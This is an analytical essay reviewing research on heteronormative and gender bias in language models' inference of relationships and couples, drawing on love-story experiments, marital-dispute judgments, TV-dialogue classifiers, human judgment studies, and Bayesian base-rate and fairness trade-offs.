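*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* shows how such a default can persist when the text contradicts it. The experiment asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, to write a short, realistic love story about a nurse. In four of the five conditions, it supplied the opening words for Claude to continue. Claude wrote 201 stories in each condition. Three other models judged the nurse's gender and the type of couple, and the table gives their average verdicts.

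| Opening words | Nurse is a man | Nurse is a woman | Different-sex couple | Same-sex couple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7% | 72.6% | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| "At the altar, the nurse and" | 2.3% | 91.7% | 94.9% | 3.3% |
| The same, then "his partner" | 86.7% | 11.6% | 68.3% | 19.9% |
| The same, then "her partner" | 0.7% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 0.7% |
| The same, then "their partner" | 3.5% | 79.1% | 89.9% | 0.7% |

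When a story opens with "the nurse and his partner", the nurse should always be a man, but about 12% of the verdicts were that the nurse was a woman. One of these stories goes straight from the opening to "her 6 AM shift". The nurse is Sarah, and the man at the altar is Marcus, who fell in love while watching her sleep between shifts. As with "his wife" in the translations, the story kept the couple a man and a woman by disregarding a detail in the text.

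"His partner" also led to more same-sex couples than "her partner" did, 19.9% against 0.7%. The paper's explanation, an association between male nurses and gay relationships, is plausible, but the word "partner" may itself suggest a gay couple more strongly when it is used about a man. The experiment tested only nurses. If "the engineer and his partner" produced just as many same-sex couples, the association would have little to do with nursing.

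In the first row, the judges classified 99% of the couples as different-sex but gave the nurse a gender in only about 74% of their verdicts. Some stories may have left it unclear which partner was the nurse. Or the judges, which were also language models, may have classified couples as different-sex when the stories didn't say so. In that case, their verdicts would reflect the presumption that the experiment was meant to measure.

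Models released since then may handle gender differently. The University of Washington (2026) reports on a study of 23,800 responses about animal characters from six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the characters, 57% had no gender, 41% were male and 2% were female. Avoiding gender may prevent some wrong guesses, but when the models did choose one, they chose male far more often. The study didn't cover couples, so it doesn't show whether newer models still pair a man with a woman by default.

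### When the prompt describes the couple

The prompts in *Safe but scripted* stated who the couple were, and none of the stories downgraded a same-gender couple. Lai wrote ten prompts, each in three versions (two men, two women, and a man and a woman), and gave them to GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3. Only 80 of the stories were about same-gender couples, so the true rate of downgrading could still be as high as about 4%, but downgrading clearly isn't common when the prompt is explicit.

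The stories still differed by type of couple. Two women tended to be an "Emotional Haven" for each other, and two men tended to be "Future Builders". Stories about a man and a woman followed a traditional "Default Template". Lai calls this benevolent stereotyping. A single story about two women comforting each other isn't hostile, and the pattern appears only across many stories. Lai identified it through qualitative analysis, which can find such themes but doesn't measure how large the differences are.

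Lai's four models recognised every couple but described different kinds of lives for them, so a model can recognise a relationship without treating the people in it fairly.

### Taking sides in a marriage

Levy, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Gender Bias in Decision-Making with Large Language Models*, tested the second ability. They wrote 29 short disputes, each beginning with the statement that the two people were married. In one, a spouse wants to send the children to private school and the other prefers public school. The researchers filled in typical women's, typical men's and gender-neutral names in all nine ordered combinations, with 20 versions of each, for 5,220 prompts in total. They then made 13 models choose which spouse was right.

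Levy and colleagues scored an answer as −1 if the model sided with the first spouse named and +1 if it sided with the second. To measure bias between women and men, they subtracted the average score when the woman came first from the average when she came second. A model that always sided with the woman would get 2, while one that simply preferred whoever came first would get zero, because that preference cancels out.

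The scores are easier to understand as percentages, so the last column of the table shows the share of disputes in which the model sides with the woman, averaged over the two orders. If that share is p, the bias score is 4p − 2, so p = (score + 2) ÷ 4.

| Model | Bias score, women against men | Sides with the woman |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 (an early OpenAI model) | 1.269 | 82% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.700 | 68% |
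| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.624 | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 0.386 | 60% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.218 | 55% |

All 13 models favoured women over men, and the first and last rows show the extremes. People with gender-neutral names were favoured more than men but less than women. Because the two names swapped places, a fair model would have sided with the woman half the time. GPT-4o did so 60% of the time, which is a modest bias in any one dispute, but a chatbot that advises many couples would repeat it many times.

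Levy and colleagues suggest that the models treat relationships as a female domain, because most of the disputes concern home and family. They didn't test disputes from other settings, such as an office, so this explanation is still a guess.

Levy and colleagues also wrote 16 of the disputes around a traditional marriage, with the first spouse in the husband's role. In one, the first spouse insists that the second stay at home with the children, but the second wants the option to work. Most models sided with the second spouse more often in these disputes than in the rest, whatever names the spouses had. Levy and colleagues conclude that the models favour the person in the traditionally female role. But that person is often also the one being told what to do, so a model that sided against anyone giving orders to another adult would give the same answers even if gender roles had no effect on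 its judgments.

The prompt always stated that the two people were married, so these models did not have to recognise a couple. In the name-replacement experiment on film dialogue, models had to recognise romance but not judge who was behaving well. The study of partner violence tested both abilities, and its models also favoured women when they judged behaviour.

The two problems need different remedies. Making a model better at recognising couples won't help a husband whose side it takes too rarely, and two husbands it mistakes for flatmates will still get advice about sharing a flat even if it is even-handed between spouses. The disputes also can't show whether a model gives two husbands worse advice than it gives a husband and wife, because Levy and colleagues compared the spouses within each marriage, and two husbands don't differ in gender.

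### What a direct question misses

A model that labels a film scene "friends" instead of "lovers" may do so partly because the lines fit both. Ambiguity is a much weaker explanation for errors in the translation test, where *abogada* and *esposa* give the gender of both women. A model that writes "his wife" has lost information that was in the source text, so this error is stronger evidence of a presumption than a missed couple in an ambiguous scene.

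The presumption is also harder for users to notice in a translation than in a direct answer about whether two people are a couple. A reader who knows no Spanish sees "The lawyer kissed his wife" as an ordinary English sentence and has no reason to question it. If the sentence comes from a witness statement or a letter to an immigration office, the wrong pronoun could make a real marriage look like a mistake or a lie.

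A model might answer a direct question correctly and still make the error. If asked whether the lawyer in the Spanish sentence is a woman, a current model would very probably answer yes. None of these studies compared a model's answer to that question with its own translation. That comparison would distinguish a model that can't process the grammar from one that can but still writes the more familiar phrase.

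Direct questions still have a clear advantage because they can include people who aren't couples and so give a false-positive rate. The translation sentences, love stories and marital disputes are all about couples. Measuring false positives in a rewriting task would require messages such as "Daniel and I are moving in together to save on rent", signed by Emma in one version and by Mark in the other, and a count of how often the summaries of each version describe the pair as a couple.

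## What the right answer is when a conversation is ambiguous

To count how often a model wrongly turns two people into a couple, researchers need to know the right answer. They can judge an answer by three standards:

- Fact: what the speakers actually are to each other.
- Evidence: what the words in this conversation support, and how strongly.
- Consensus: what most readers would guess.

The jumper exchange shows how these can give different answers. Suppose Emma and Daniel are a sister and brother who share a flat. The right answer is "siblings" if we judge by fact, but "couple" if we judge by consensus, because most people who see a man's and a woman's name above those messages will assume they are a couple. If we judge by the evidence, no single label is right, and the messages might justify 40% confidence in a couple, 30% in siblings and 30% in flatmates.

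A model that then answers "couple" with 95% confidence agrees with the consensus, but it is wrong about the actual relationship and far more confident than the evidence justifies. A model that answers "siblings" is correct, but only by luck, since nothing in the messages favours that answer.

DDRel's labels come from film plots, so they give the characters' actual relationships. SCRIPTS's labels are meant to reflect what the evidence in a conversation supports, but they are set by a consensus of three annotators. Neither kind of label alone can show whether a model was more confident than the evidence warrants, so the choice of standard matters for research on bias.

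### Working out what the evidence supports

In principle, researchers can calculate what the evidence supports using Bayes' rule, which combines a starting belief about each possibility with how well that possibility predicts what happened. Wang and Jara-Ettinger (2025), in *When Seating Matters*, did this for a very simple social judgement. A person called Purple enters a meeting room where Yellow is already sitting, and chooses a seat. An observer has to work out how much Purple likes Yellow:

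p(attitude | seat, room) ∝ p(seat | attitude, room) × p(attitude)

The left side is the probability of each attitude after the observer has seen the choice, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term on the right is how likely Purple would be to choose that seat, given that attitude. The second is how likely the attitude was before the observer saw the choice, and the researchers made all attitudes equally likely.

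If the seat beside Yellow is also the nearest to the door, Purple might take it even if indifferent to Yellow, so the choice is weak evidence of liking. If Purple crosses the whole room to sit beside Yellow, the choice is likely only if Purple likes Yellow. Ratings from 49 people across 30 such pictures correlated at 0.93 with the best version of a calculation based on this reasoning. A simple rule that closer means friendlier did almost as well overall, at 0.91. But when the distance between Purple and Yellow was the same, people's ratings still varied with how far Purple had walked, which the calculation predicted and the simple rule could not.

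Here, what people agree on nearly matches what the evidence supports, but the researchers had told participants how seating affects conversation. Nobody has comparable rules for dialogue. To work out what the evidence supports in the jumper exchange, a researcher would need to know how often couples, siblings and flatmates write each of those lines, and how likely each relationship was before seeing them.

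### A model built to stereotype

In *Subversive Characters and Stereotyping Readers*, Chang, Ho and Bamman (2024) trained a "stereotyping reader", a model that judges what characters sound like, even when that differs from what they are. They use "stereotype" to mean the typical way television portrays a relationship, which need not involve a belief about gender or ethnicity.

The researchers used the scripts of 787 pilots, the first episodes of television series. They used 552 for training, 115 for development and 120 for testing. Pilots suit the task because viewers need no background knowledge to follow them. GPT-4o extracted the characters' relationships from Wikipedia pages, and the researchers merged similar labels into 28 types. When a pair of characters fitted several types, they used the most specific one. In a check of 50 series, 82% of GPT-4o's extractions were right. The researchers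 verified all the labels in the development and test sets but not those in the training set, so many of the training labels are probably wrong.

The model was based on Longformer, a network from 2020 that turns long texts into numbers. It combined everything one character said in a scene, everything the other said, and a summary of the rest of the scene. The best version matched the Wikipedia label 36.7% of the time, compared with 26.5% for always answering "colleague", the most common label.

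Chang and colleagues didn't expect high accuracy, because a single scene often doesn't show how two characters are related. They used accuracy only to choose between versions of the model, and were more interested in the wrong answers. In *Gilmore Girls*, for example, teenage Rory tells her mother, "Lorelai, go to your room!" Rory is Lorelai's child, but the researchers want the model to answer "parent". The model has learned from hundreds of series how television parents usually talk, so that answer would show that Rory is talking like one. A mismatch with the true label is therefore information about the scene, and the researchers call such departures from the usual pattern subversion.

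By this reasoning, GPT-4o's labelling of the father and son in SCRIPTS as siblings would count as a discovery. The father does sound like a sibling, but the label is still wrong about who he is, since the text mentions the parent-teacher meeting.

However, 63% of the best model's answers were mismatches, which is surely too many for all of them to be television writers subverting stereotypes. Many must be errors, or scenes where the dialogue has nothing to do with the relationship. As a check, Chang and colleagues listed the words most typical of each predicted label. The list for spouses sensibly includes "honey" and "marriage", but the list for siblings includes "whistledown" and "hastings", names from the period drama *Bridgerton*, so it partly reflects the plot of one series. They also didn't compare the model's answers with the guesses of actual viewers, so whether those answers reflect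 a consensus is untested.

### Brothers, colleagues and a daughter who sounds like a sister

Chang and colleagues then applied the model to several series across many seasons. The table shows how often it gave selected labels in the first and last seasons they examined.

| Pair | True relationship | First season | Last season examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niles and Frasier, *Frasier* | Brothers | Sibling 51.0%, colleague 13.7%, parent 9.8%, spouse 9.8% | Sibling 26.6%, colleague 24.1%, parent 21.5%, spouse 11.4% |
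| Raj and Howard, *The Big Bang Theory* | Colleagues | Colleague 70.2%, spouse 0% | Colleague 46.4%, spouse 2.4% |
| Rory and Lorelai, *Gilmore Girls* | Daughter and mother | Child 37.3%, sibling 33.3% | Child 19.2%, sibling 40.4% |
| Lorelai and Emily, *Gilmore Girls* | Daughter and mother | Child 76.7%, sibling 3.3% | Child 68.0%, sibling 20.0% |

In one episode of *Frasier*, a party guest finds Frasier's closeness to his brother Niles odd, and Frasier concludes that she takes them for "some sort of … couple". The model rarely labelled them spouses, doing so in 19.4% of their scenes in the fourth season and in under 12% in every other season. By the last season, it labelled Niles as Frasier's colleague or parent nearly as often as his sibling. Chang and colleagues interpret this as two men inventing a relationship that has no name. But both brothers are psychiatrists, so the model may have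 answered "colleague" simply because they were talking about work.

Raj and Howard work at the same university and sometimes bicker like a married couple, which other characters remark on. The model's "spouse" answers rose to 7.4% in season seven and fell back to 2.4% in season eight. Those percentages would fit five scenes out of 68 and two out of 84, which are too few to show a trend. The researchers' close reading of the episodes is better evidence for their claim than the model's answers are.

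The *Gilmore Girls* result is the most convincing because it compares two mother-daughter pairs in the same series. Lorelai tells Emily that she and Rory are best friends first, but that she and Emily are "mother and daughter always". In the first season, the model gave the true label twice as often for Lorelai and Emily as for Rory and Lorelai. A general weakness at recognising daughters can't explain that difference.

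Such results are easy to over-interpret. Sheldon and Penny are friends in *The Big Bang Theory*, but the model labelled them colleagues in 31% to 46% of their scenes, depending on the season, and friends in only 7% to 24%. Chang and colleagues suggest that this is because Penny acts as a kind of adviser on Sheldon's social life. A simpler explanation is that "colleague" was the most common label in the training data, so the model tended to choose it when it was uncertain.

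### What removing the names changed

Chang and colleagues also tested general-purpose language models, prompting each with the scene and a list of labels. They ran every test twice, once with the characters' names and once with placeholders such as "ENTITY 5". Both Longformer versions in the table had the summary of the whole scene.

| Model | Names kept | Names removed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 24.3% | 19.7% |
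| Llama 3 70B, with one worked example | 24.2% | 21.2% |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 24.1% | 18.1% |
| Longformer, trained on scenes with names | 34.8% | 24.8% |
| Longformer, trained on scenes without names | 36.7% | 33.8% |

The prompted models scored three to six points lower without names, and even with names they scored below the 26.5% baseline. That baseline is a slightly unfair comparison, because the prompts didn't include the fact that "colleague" was the most common label.

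One explanation for the drop is that names carry social information, such as gender or a shared surname. Another is that the models memorized facts about the shows during training. A model trained on text about Frasier and Niles Crane can identify them as brothers without evidence from the scene.

The Longformer trained with names lost ten points, although none of the test series were in the data Chang and colleagues trained it on. It therefore can't have learned those characters' relationships from that data, which favours the first explanation. However, a model that has always seen names may also cope badly with placeholders it has never met. (Chang and colleagues write that removing names doesn't significantly hurt their trained models, but this version is a clear exception.)

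Memory could still affect the prompted models' answers even with names removed. Chang and colleagues' example of an anonymised scene is a well-known exchange from the pilot of *House*, which a large model might recognise from the dialogue alone. The worked example they gave Llama uses placeholders for the speakers but leaves the name "Midge" in the heading. Placeholders might also lower accuracy by making it harder to track who is speaking. The experiment can't separate these causes. Replacing the names with invented ones that keep each character's gender and any shared surname would remove most of the help from memory while preserving the social information.

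### How well people judge relationships

People do very well at an easier version of the task. In *Human Observers Are Accurate in Judging Personal Relationships in Real-life Settings*, Liebst, Baggesen and colleagues (2023) watched 285 pairs of people in public places, judged whether they knew each other, and then asked them. The observers were very accurate, and one useful cue was whether the two people interacted directly.

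Telling friends from lovers is harder. Griffiths, Lockington and colleagues (2017), in *Accuracy and Consensus in Judgments of Male-Female Dyads*, had a male and a female researcher watch the same young man and woman for 90 seconds, then interviewed the pair. The two observers didn't agree on whether the pair were friends or romantically involved. The female observers were more accurate, while the male observers tended to see romance that wasn't there. This is a conference poster, and its abstract gives no figures. A model makes the same error as the male observers when it labels a man and a woman who share a taxi as a couple.

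People can disagree considerably about relationships even when they have much more information. In *Conversational linguistic features inform social-relational inference*, Schmidt, Tran and colleagues (2025) showed 57 people an episode of the reality series *Survivor* and repeatedly asked which of two contestants had the stronger friendship with a third. The median correlation between two viewers' answers was 0.47 for friendships and 0.36 for rivalries, where 1 would mean identical patterns of answers. These correlations are well above chance, but the viewers still formed quite different ideas of who was close to whom, even after seeing faces, hearing voices and reading captions.

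### The presumption that strangers are straight

Psychologists have found that people also show heteronormative bias when they judge individuals. People guess strangers' sexual orientation somewhat better than chance, but they label far more of them straight than actually are. Lick and Johnson (2016), in *Straight until proven gay*, tested whether people did this only because they knew most people are straight. Participants still favoured "straight" when they believed each person had a 50% chance of being gay, and when the researchers told them how many gay people were in the set. They were only somewhat sensitive to that information.

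Lick and Johnson offer another explanation, based on how masculine or feminine someone looks. People accepted a wider range of appearances as straight than as gay. Looking at exaggerated examples, such as very masculine men's faces, led participants to accept a wider range as gay, and the bias became smaller.

*The straight categorization bias* (Alt, Lick and Johnson, 2020) draws on nine studies to argue that people avoid the label "gay" when unsure because they think applying it wrongly could put someone in harm's way. They therefore gather and weigh information in a way that favours "straight". A person with this motive might describe two women as friends out of caution, even if the idea of a couple doesn't seem strange to them. Language models could behave similarly if their developers have trained them to avoid sensitive guesses about people, though the effect on the women would be the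 same whatever the reason.

Viera and colleagues dispute the role of stigma. They invented groups, varied how common and how stigmatised each one was, and had people sort strangers into them by appearance. Participants favoured the more common group, but stigma made no consistent difference, and a further study with a group that faces real stigma gave similar results. This doesn't necessarily contradict Lick and Johnson. People come to an experiment with a lifelong impression of how common gay people are, and a sentence in the instructions may not override it. They have no such impression of an invented group, so they can only use the numbers they are given.

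People also make this presumption when they hear a voice. In-Mind's review *Straight talk about gaydar* describes a 2015 study in which listeners categorised most speakers as straight, and decided late and with uncertainty that a speaker was gay.

These experiments concern one person at a time, judged from looks or voice. In relationship inference, presuming that people are straight could lead a reader to rule out a couple before considering the words. Someone who assumes that each of two women is straight won't think of them as a couple, whatever they say. This is plausible, but no experiment appears to have given people the same conversation under different names, as Sancheti and colleagues did with models.

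Listeners do presume this way in real conversations. In *Speaking as a Lesbian*, Land and Kitzinger (2005) examined 150 telephone calls from five lesbian households in England. With family and friends, the women made their sexuality apparent through jokes, topics and the way they referred to people, much as heterosexual speakers do. But the people they spoke to sometimes presumed they were heterosexual. The women corrected some of these presumptions and let others pass.

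When nobody corrects an assumption, it becomes part of the transcript. Suppose a mechanic asks a woman whether her husband will collect the car, and she answers that someone will be there at five. A reader would reasonably infer that she has a husband, even if her wife is the one who collects the car. A model could therefore follow the evidence carefully and still reproduce the mechanic's heteronormative bias. Kitzinger (2005), in *Heteronormativity in action*, found a subtler version of this bias in 59 calls to doctors outside office hours. Speakers used words for family members in ways that treated the heterosexual family as normal, although they were only trying to get medical help.

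### People and GPT compared

If people make such presumptions, a model might make fewer. *Did You Really Mean That?* (Cavaness, Ferland and Koutstaal, 2025), a University of Minnesota study, compared people with models, but its questions were about individual speakers, not relationships.

The researchers had 33 people talk about their daily activities with an assistant that seemed automated but that a researcher controlled from another room. They then showed short fragments of these conversations to 37 other people, who wrote three inferences about the speaker in each. GPT did the same task, either without a persona or in the role of a man or a woman, whose age was sometimes given as 22. A research assistant judged whether each inference contained a stereotype.

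| Source | Inferences | Rated stereotyped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3,198 | 355 | 11% |
| GPT | 1,364 | 28 | 2% |
| All | 4,552 (as published) | 383 | 8.4% |

(The first two rows add up to 4,562, ten more than the published total, which makes no practical difference.) Of GPT's 28 stereotyped inferences, 18 came from versions with a persona. The stereotyped inferences were most often about personality (37%).

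The gap between people and GPT is large, but one rater decided what counted as a stereotype, and some of the published examples are questionable. In one, a speaker hoped to sleep for at least twelve hours because they could stay in bed the next morning, and a participant inferred that the speaker had sleep problems. That inference is hasty, but it isn't obviously based on a belief about a group, which the study's definition of a stereotype requires. The human participants may have been jumping to conclusions more than stereotyping.

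The task also made it easy for GPT to avoid stereotypes, because it could write three cautious remarks about any fragment, which a model can't do when it has to choose between "spouses" and "friends". GPT's 2% is a good result for what it volunteers about a speaker, but it is little evidence of which label GPT would choose for a couple.

### Whether agreement with annotators shows a lack of bias

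Studies often measure how well a model judges by its agreement with human annotators, so if the annotators share a presumption, a model scores higher by copying it.

Suppose annotators read 100 ambiguous conversations twice, once between Emma and Daniel and once between Emma and Sophie. They label 70 of the conversations romantic with the first pair of names, but only 30 of those 70 with the second. A model that ignores the names must give the same answer to both versions of a conversation, so it disagrees with the annotators at least once for each of the 40 conversations whose label changed. It can agree with them on at most 160 of the 200 answers, or 80%, while a model that copies all their answers reaches 100%. A researcher who scored the models by this agreement would conclude that the biased model was better.

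The answer key can depend on who the annotators are. In *At the Crossroads of Conspicuous and Concealable*, gay men and lesbians gave the label "gay" to 36% of the people they saw, while straight participants gave it to 27%. Participants also labelled Asian men gay more often than they did White men, and Black men less often. A model trained on such labels could learn an ethnic stereotype even if nobody mentioned ethnicity in the instructions.

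Annotators' beliefs matter as well as their identities. In *Belief in Gender Role Stereotypes Moderates the Use of Gender Typicality Cues*, De La Mare, Taylor and Lee (2024) found that how people used masculine or feminine appearance to judge sexual orientation varied with how strongly they believed in gender role stereotypes. Many studies report annotators' ages and genders, which wouldn't reveal these beliefs.

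There is still a good argument for valuing agreement. In *Consensus enables accurate social judgments*, Bjornsdottir and colleagues (2021) point out that people can't all be accurate unless they use cues in broadly the same way. If annotators disagree about a scene, either most of them are factually wrong or the scene supports several answers. But consensus doesn't guarantee accuracy, because everyone can rely on the same misleading cue. If a hundred readers all take Emma and Daniel for a couple because of their names, their agreement adds no evidence beyond what the messages show.

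A mixed group of annotators would help, especially if researchers kept each person's answers instead of only the majority's. A minority who see two women as a couple may have noticed a cue the others missed, and a majority vote would discard their answer. Researchers could also give different annotators the same conversation with different names, to measure the annotators' bias before using their answers to measure a model's.

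Labels based on fact avoid some of these problems, but people usually have to produce them too. DDRel's test set has no same-gender couples, perhaps partly because the dataset was restricted to typical relationships. Asking the speakers themselves, as Liebst and Griffiths did, removes the annotator's presumption, but two women in a relationship who are careful about whom they tell may say they are friends.

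## When relying on a base rate counts as bias

Even with perfectly reliable labels, researchers who found lower romantic recall for same-gender couples wouldn't yet have shown that a model was biased. Someone could defend the model like this:

1. Two people of the same gender who talk to each other are less often a couple than a man and a woman who do.
2. A good reasoner takes base rates into account.
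3. The model is therefore right to want more evidence before it labels two women a couple, and its lower recall is a result of reasoning correctly.

The first premise is probably true of most collections of conversations, because there are many more same-gender friends than same-gender couples. The second is ordinary statistics. The argument leaves out details that determine whether the conclusion follows.

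### The argument in numbers

Bayes' rule is easiest to use here in terms of odds:

odds after reading = odds before reading × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times as likely the words are between lovers as between other people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of the man-woman pairs in some collection of messages are couples, but only 5% of the same-gender pairs are. Suppose also that an exchange contains words that are four times as likely between lovers, so the likelihood ratio is 4.

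- For a man and a woman, 30% means odds of 3 to 7. Multiplying by four gives 12 to 7, or 12 ÷ 19 = 63%.
- For two women, 5% means odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying by four gives 4 to 19, or 4 ÷ 23 = 17%.

If the model answers "couple" whenever the probability is above one half, it will label Emma and Daniel a couple and Emma and Sophie something else, although both pairs wrote the same words. The probability reaches one half for Emma and Daniel if a couple is 2.3 times as likely as a non-couple to write what they wrote, but for Emma and Sophie a couple would have to be 19 times as likely.

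This calculation contains no mistake or stereotyped assumption, because 17% is what the evidence warrants if the 5% is right.

Philosophers have worried about the same argument applied to race and crime. *Moral Obligation and Epistemic Risk* quotes Tamar Gendler, who argued in 2011 that as long as crime rates differ between racial groups, a perfectly rational person will behave differently towards their members. Living in such a society, she wrote, seems to make it impossible "to be both rational and equitable". Gendler called this a "sad conclusion", and the paper disputes it.

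The model's inference can't be faulted simply for failing to treat Emma and Sophie as individuals, because every inference about a relationship generalises from other people. A model that ignored the names and relied on "love you" would still be generalising from how other people use those words to what these two mean by them. In *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, Beeghly argues that the theory that this failure is what makes stereotyping wrong is inadequate however one interprets it. The objection therefore has to be to the particular generalisation the model made from the names.

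### Whose base rate?

The 5% has to be estimated from data, and the share of couples varies widely between datasets. Couples account for 42% of the conversations in the DDRel test set, which is drawn from film scripts, but for only 12% of the acquainted pairs in Guan and colleagues' face-to-face transcripts. A model that learned from films how common couples are would greatly overestimate their share of ordinary conversations. Defending the model would require a figure that separates the pairs by gender, and neither of these does.

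Narrower groups have their own base rates. Two women who share a home and a dog are much more likely to be a couple than two women picked at random from an office chat. In a support group for lesbian mothers, 60% of the pairs who discuss their children's bedtime might be couples, and the same affectionate words would raise the probability to 86%. If the conversation shows that the speakers are in such a group and a model still starts from 5%, it is using the wrong base rate.

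People make a similar mistake. In *When Type 2 Processing Misfires*, participants followed base rates in about a quarter of the problems where the base rates weren't valid. Those who relied on base rates most in the valid problems also tended to do so in the invalid ones.

A model's expectations may also come from how often writers mention something, which can differ from how often it happens. Female couples were far rarer in the stories that Shieh and colleagues collected than in the US population. If a model's starting belief about real pairs of women were too low by the same factor (0.28), it would be 1.4% instead of 5%, and the affectionate words would raise it to about 5% instead of 17%.

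Labels can even erase a base rate. Suppose a company uses the model above to label a thousand same-gender pairs, then trains its next model on the results. Fifty of the pairs are couples, but the evidence for each pair is too weak to raise the probability of a couple to one half, so the model labels none of them as couples. If the next model learns a starting probability of zero, no evidence can raise it, because under Bayes' rule zero multiplied by any ratio is still zero. Real models rarely become that certain, but the DDRel test set also contains no same-gender couples.

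### Whether the same words are equally strong evidence

The defence also depends on affectionate words having the same likelihood ratio for every pair, which there is no good reason to expect. Where male friends rarely write "love you" to each other, the phrase might be 20 times as likely between two men who are a couple as between two who aren't. Even with a base rate of 5%, the probability that they are a couple would then be 51%, and "couple" would be the better guess. If female friends write it all the time, the ratio for two women might be only two, which gives a probability of about 10%.

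A good reasoner would therefore consider gender twice, once in the base rate and once in interpreting the words. These can shift the estimate in opposite directions. A model might lower its estimate that two men are a couple because couples are rarer among pairs of men, but fail to account for how unusual their words would be between male friends. It would then be using only the statistics that make a couple less likely.

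Among same-gender pairs, Llama 2 7B gave the romantic label less often to two men than to two women. To justify this difference, a defender would need to show that pairs of men who talk are less often couples than pairs of women who talk, or that the same words mean something different when two men say them to each other. The film-dialogue experiment provides no evidence of either.

### How far a name should move the answer

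If the likelihood ratios are equal, the base rates determine how much a change of names should matter. Odds of 3 to 7 are about eight times as high as odds of 1 to 19, so replacing Daniel with Sophie should divide the odds by about eight in every conversation. A larger drop would mean that the model was exaggerating the difference between the groups.

Dividing the odds by eight changes the probability a lot when the evidence is weak and very little when it is strong. Suppose the speakers mention their own wedding anniversary, and that this is a thousand times more likely between lovers. The probability that they are a couple is then 99.8% for a man and a woman and 98.1% for two women, so a reasonable model would answer "couple" in both cases.

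So a base rate can excuse hesitation over the jumper exchange, but not an error that contradicts the text. A translation service made such an error when it turned a female lawyer's wife into "his wife", as did Claude when it opened a story with "the nurse and his partner" and then made the nurse a woman. Even if common phrases caused these errors, the text had already given each person's gender.

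The base-rate defence also fits the oldest evidence poorly. It applies to a model that weighs the words properly and then adjusts for the base rate, but Llama 2 7B could barely tell romantic conversations from others. The model may have learned that couples are usually a man and a woman, but it wasn't combining that with a careful reading of the scene.

Newer models infer more from what the speakers say, so the base-rate defence could fit them better. Recall alone can't show whether it does, because a model that puts the probability that Emma and Sophie are a couple at 17% and one that puts it at 2% both answer "friends".

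### What a single label does to a small difference

Forcing a model to choose one answer can turn a small difference in probability between groups into a total difference in labels. Suppose 30% of man-woman pairs and 25% of pairs of women were couples, and couples were 2.5 times as likely as other pairs to write certain words. The probability that a pair who wrote those words was a couple would be 52% for a man and a woman and 45% for two women, which most people would regard as about the same. But with a cut-off of 50%, the model would label every such man-woman pair a couple and no such pair of women, so its recall for couples in these conversations would be 100% for the first group and zero for the second.

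Base rates justify the two probabilities. They don't justify the cut-off, which is a decision about which mistakes to risk. One half is the right place only if missing a couple is exactly as bad as wrongly labelling two friends one. In general, the label is worth giving when

probability > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

At 17%, Emma and Sophie should get the label if missing a real couple would be more than 4.75 times as bad as mislabelling two friends. That seems plausible for an assistant deciding whether to show a page about joint travel insurance, because friends can ignore the page. But if a program writes "and her wife Sophie" in an email to Emma's manager, mislabelling two friends could be much worse than missing a couple.

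In *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*, Bolinger argues that someone who concludes that Jones is a janitor because most Salvadoreans at the school are janitors may have the probability right. She objects to accepting the conclusion, which means ruling out the possibility that it is false, when the evidence is too weak given how bad a mistake would be. By this standard, a model can reasonably estimate an 83% chance that Emma and Sophie are not a couple, but it makes an error if it then treats the question as settled and calls Sophie "your friend" in everything it writes.

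Bolinger was writing about people's beliefs, but the distinction is easier to apply to software. A program can store a probability, use a neutral phrase such as "you and Sophie", or ask what the relationship is, although the experiment on film dialogue didn't allow any of these options.

### Three standards of fairness

Researchers who study fairness in prediction have proposed several standards that a model could meet, and the base-rate argument sets them against each other.

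Equal recall requires the model to find the same share of the couples in each group. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) calls this equal opportunity. The paper also defines a stricter standard, equalized odds, which adds a requirement of equal false-positive rates. Under equalized odds, a model's answers may differ between groups only because the share of actual couples differs, so the model can't use gender as a stand-in for the relationship.

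Calibration requires a model's probabilities to match actual frequencies. For example, about 60% of the pairs it gives a 60% chance of being a couple should be couples, and this should hold separately for same-gender pairs and for other pairs.

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines a decision as fair to a person if it would be the same if that person belonged to a different group. Name replacement is a rough test of this.

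To see the conflict, take 1,000 man-woman pairs, of whom 300 are couples, and 1,000 same-gender pairs, of whom 50 are. Affectionate words appear in 80% of couples' conversations and 20% of everyone else's, so the likelihood ratio is again four. One model uses the names and calculates correctly. The other ignores them and gives every affectionate conversation the same score, 46%, which is the share of couples among all of them. Both answer "couple" above 40%. (With a cut-off at one half, the model that ignores names would never answer "couple". Its recall would be perfectly equal, at zero.)

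| | Uses names: man and woman | Uses names: same gender | Ignores names: man and woman | Ignores names: same gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for affectionate conversations | 63% | 17% | 46% | 46% |
| True share of couples among them | 63% | 17% | 63% | 17% |
| Romantic recall | 80% | 0% | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Correct labels overall | 80% | 95% | 80% | 80% |

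The model that uses names is calibrated and labels more pairs correctly, but it misses all 50 same-gender couples. The model that ignores names finds 40 of them, but its scores are miscalibrated for both groups, and 190 of the 230 same-gender pairs it labels as couples are not couples.

Better engineering wouldn't remove the conflict unless it made the model almost perfect. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove this for three conditions: calibration in each group, the same average score for true positives in each group (here, the couples), and the same average score for true negatives (everyone else). The heart of it takes a few lines. For one group, let p be the share of couples, y the couples' average score and x the others' average score. If the model is calibrated, the average score of the whole group is p,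 so

p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, and therefore x ÷ (1 − y) = p ÷ (1 − p)

If x and y are the same in both groups, the left side is the same, so the base rates must be equal. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x is 0 and y is 1, which makes the division impossible. In the example, the calibrated model gives couples an average score of 52% if they are a man and a woman, and 14% if they are the same gender.

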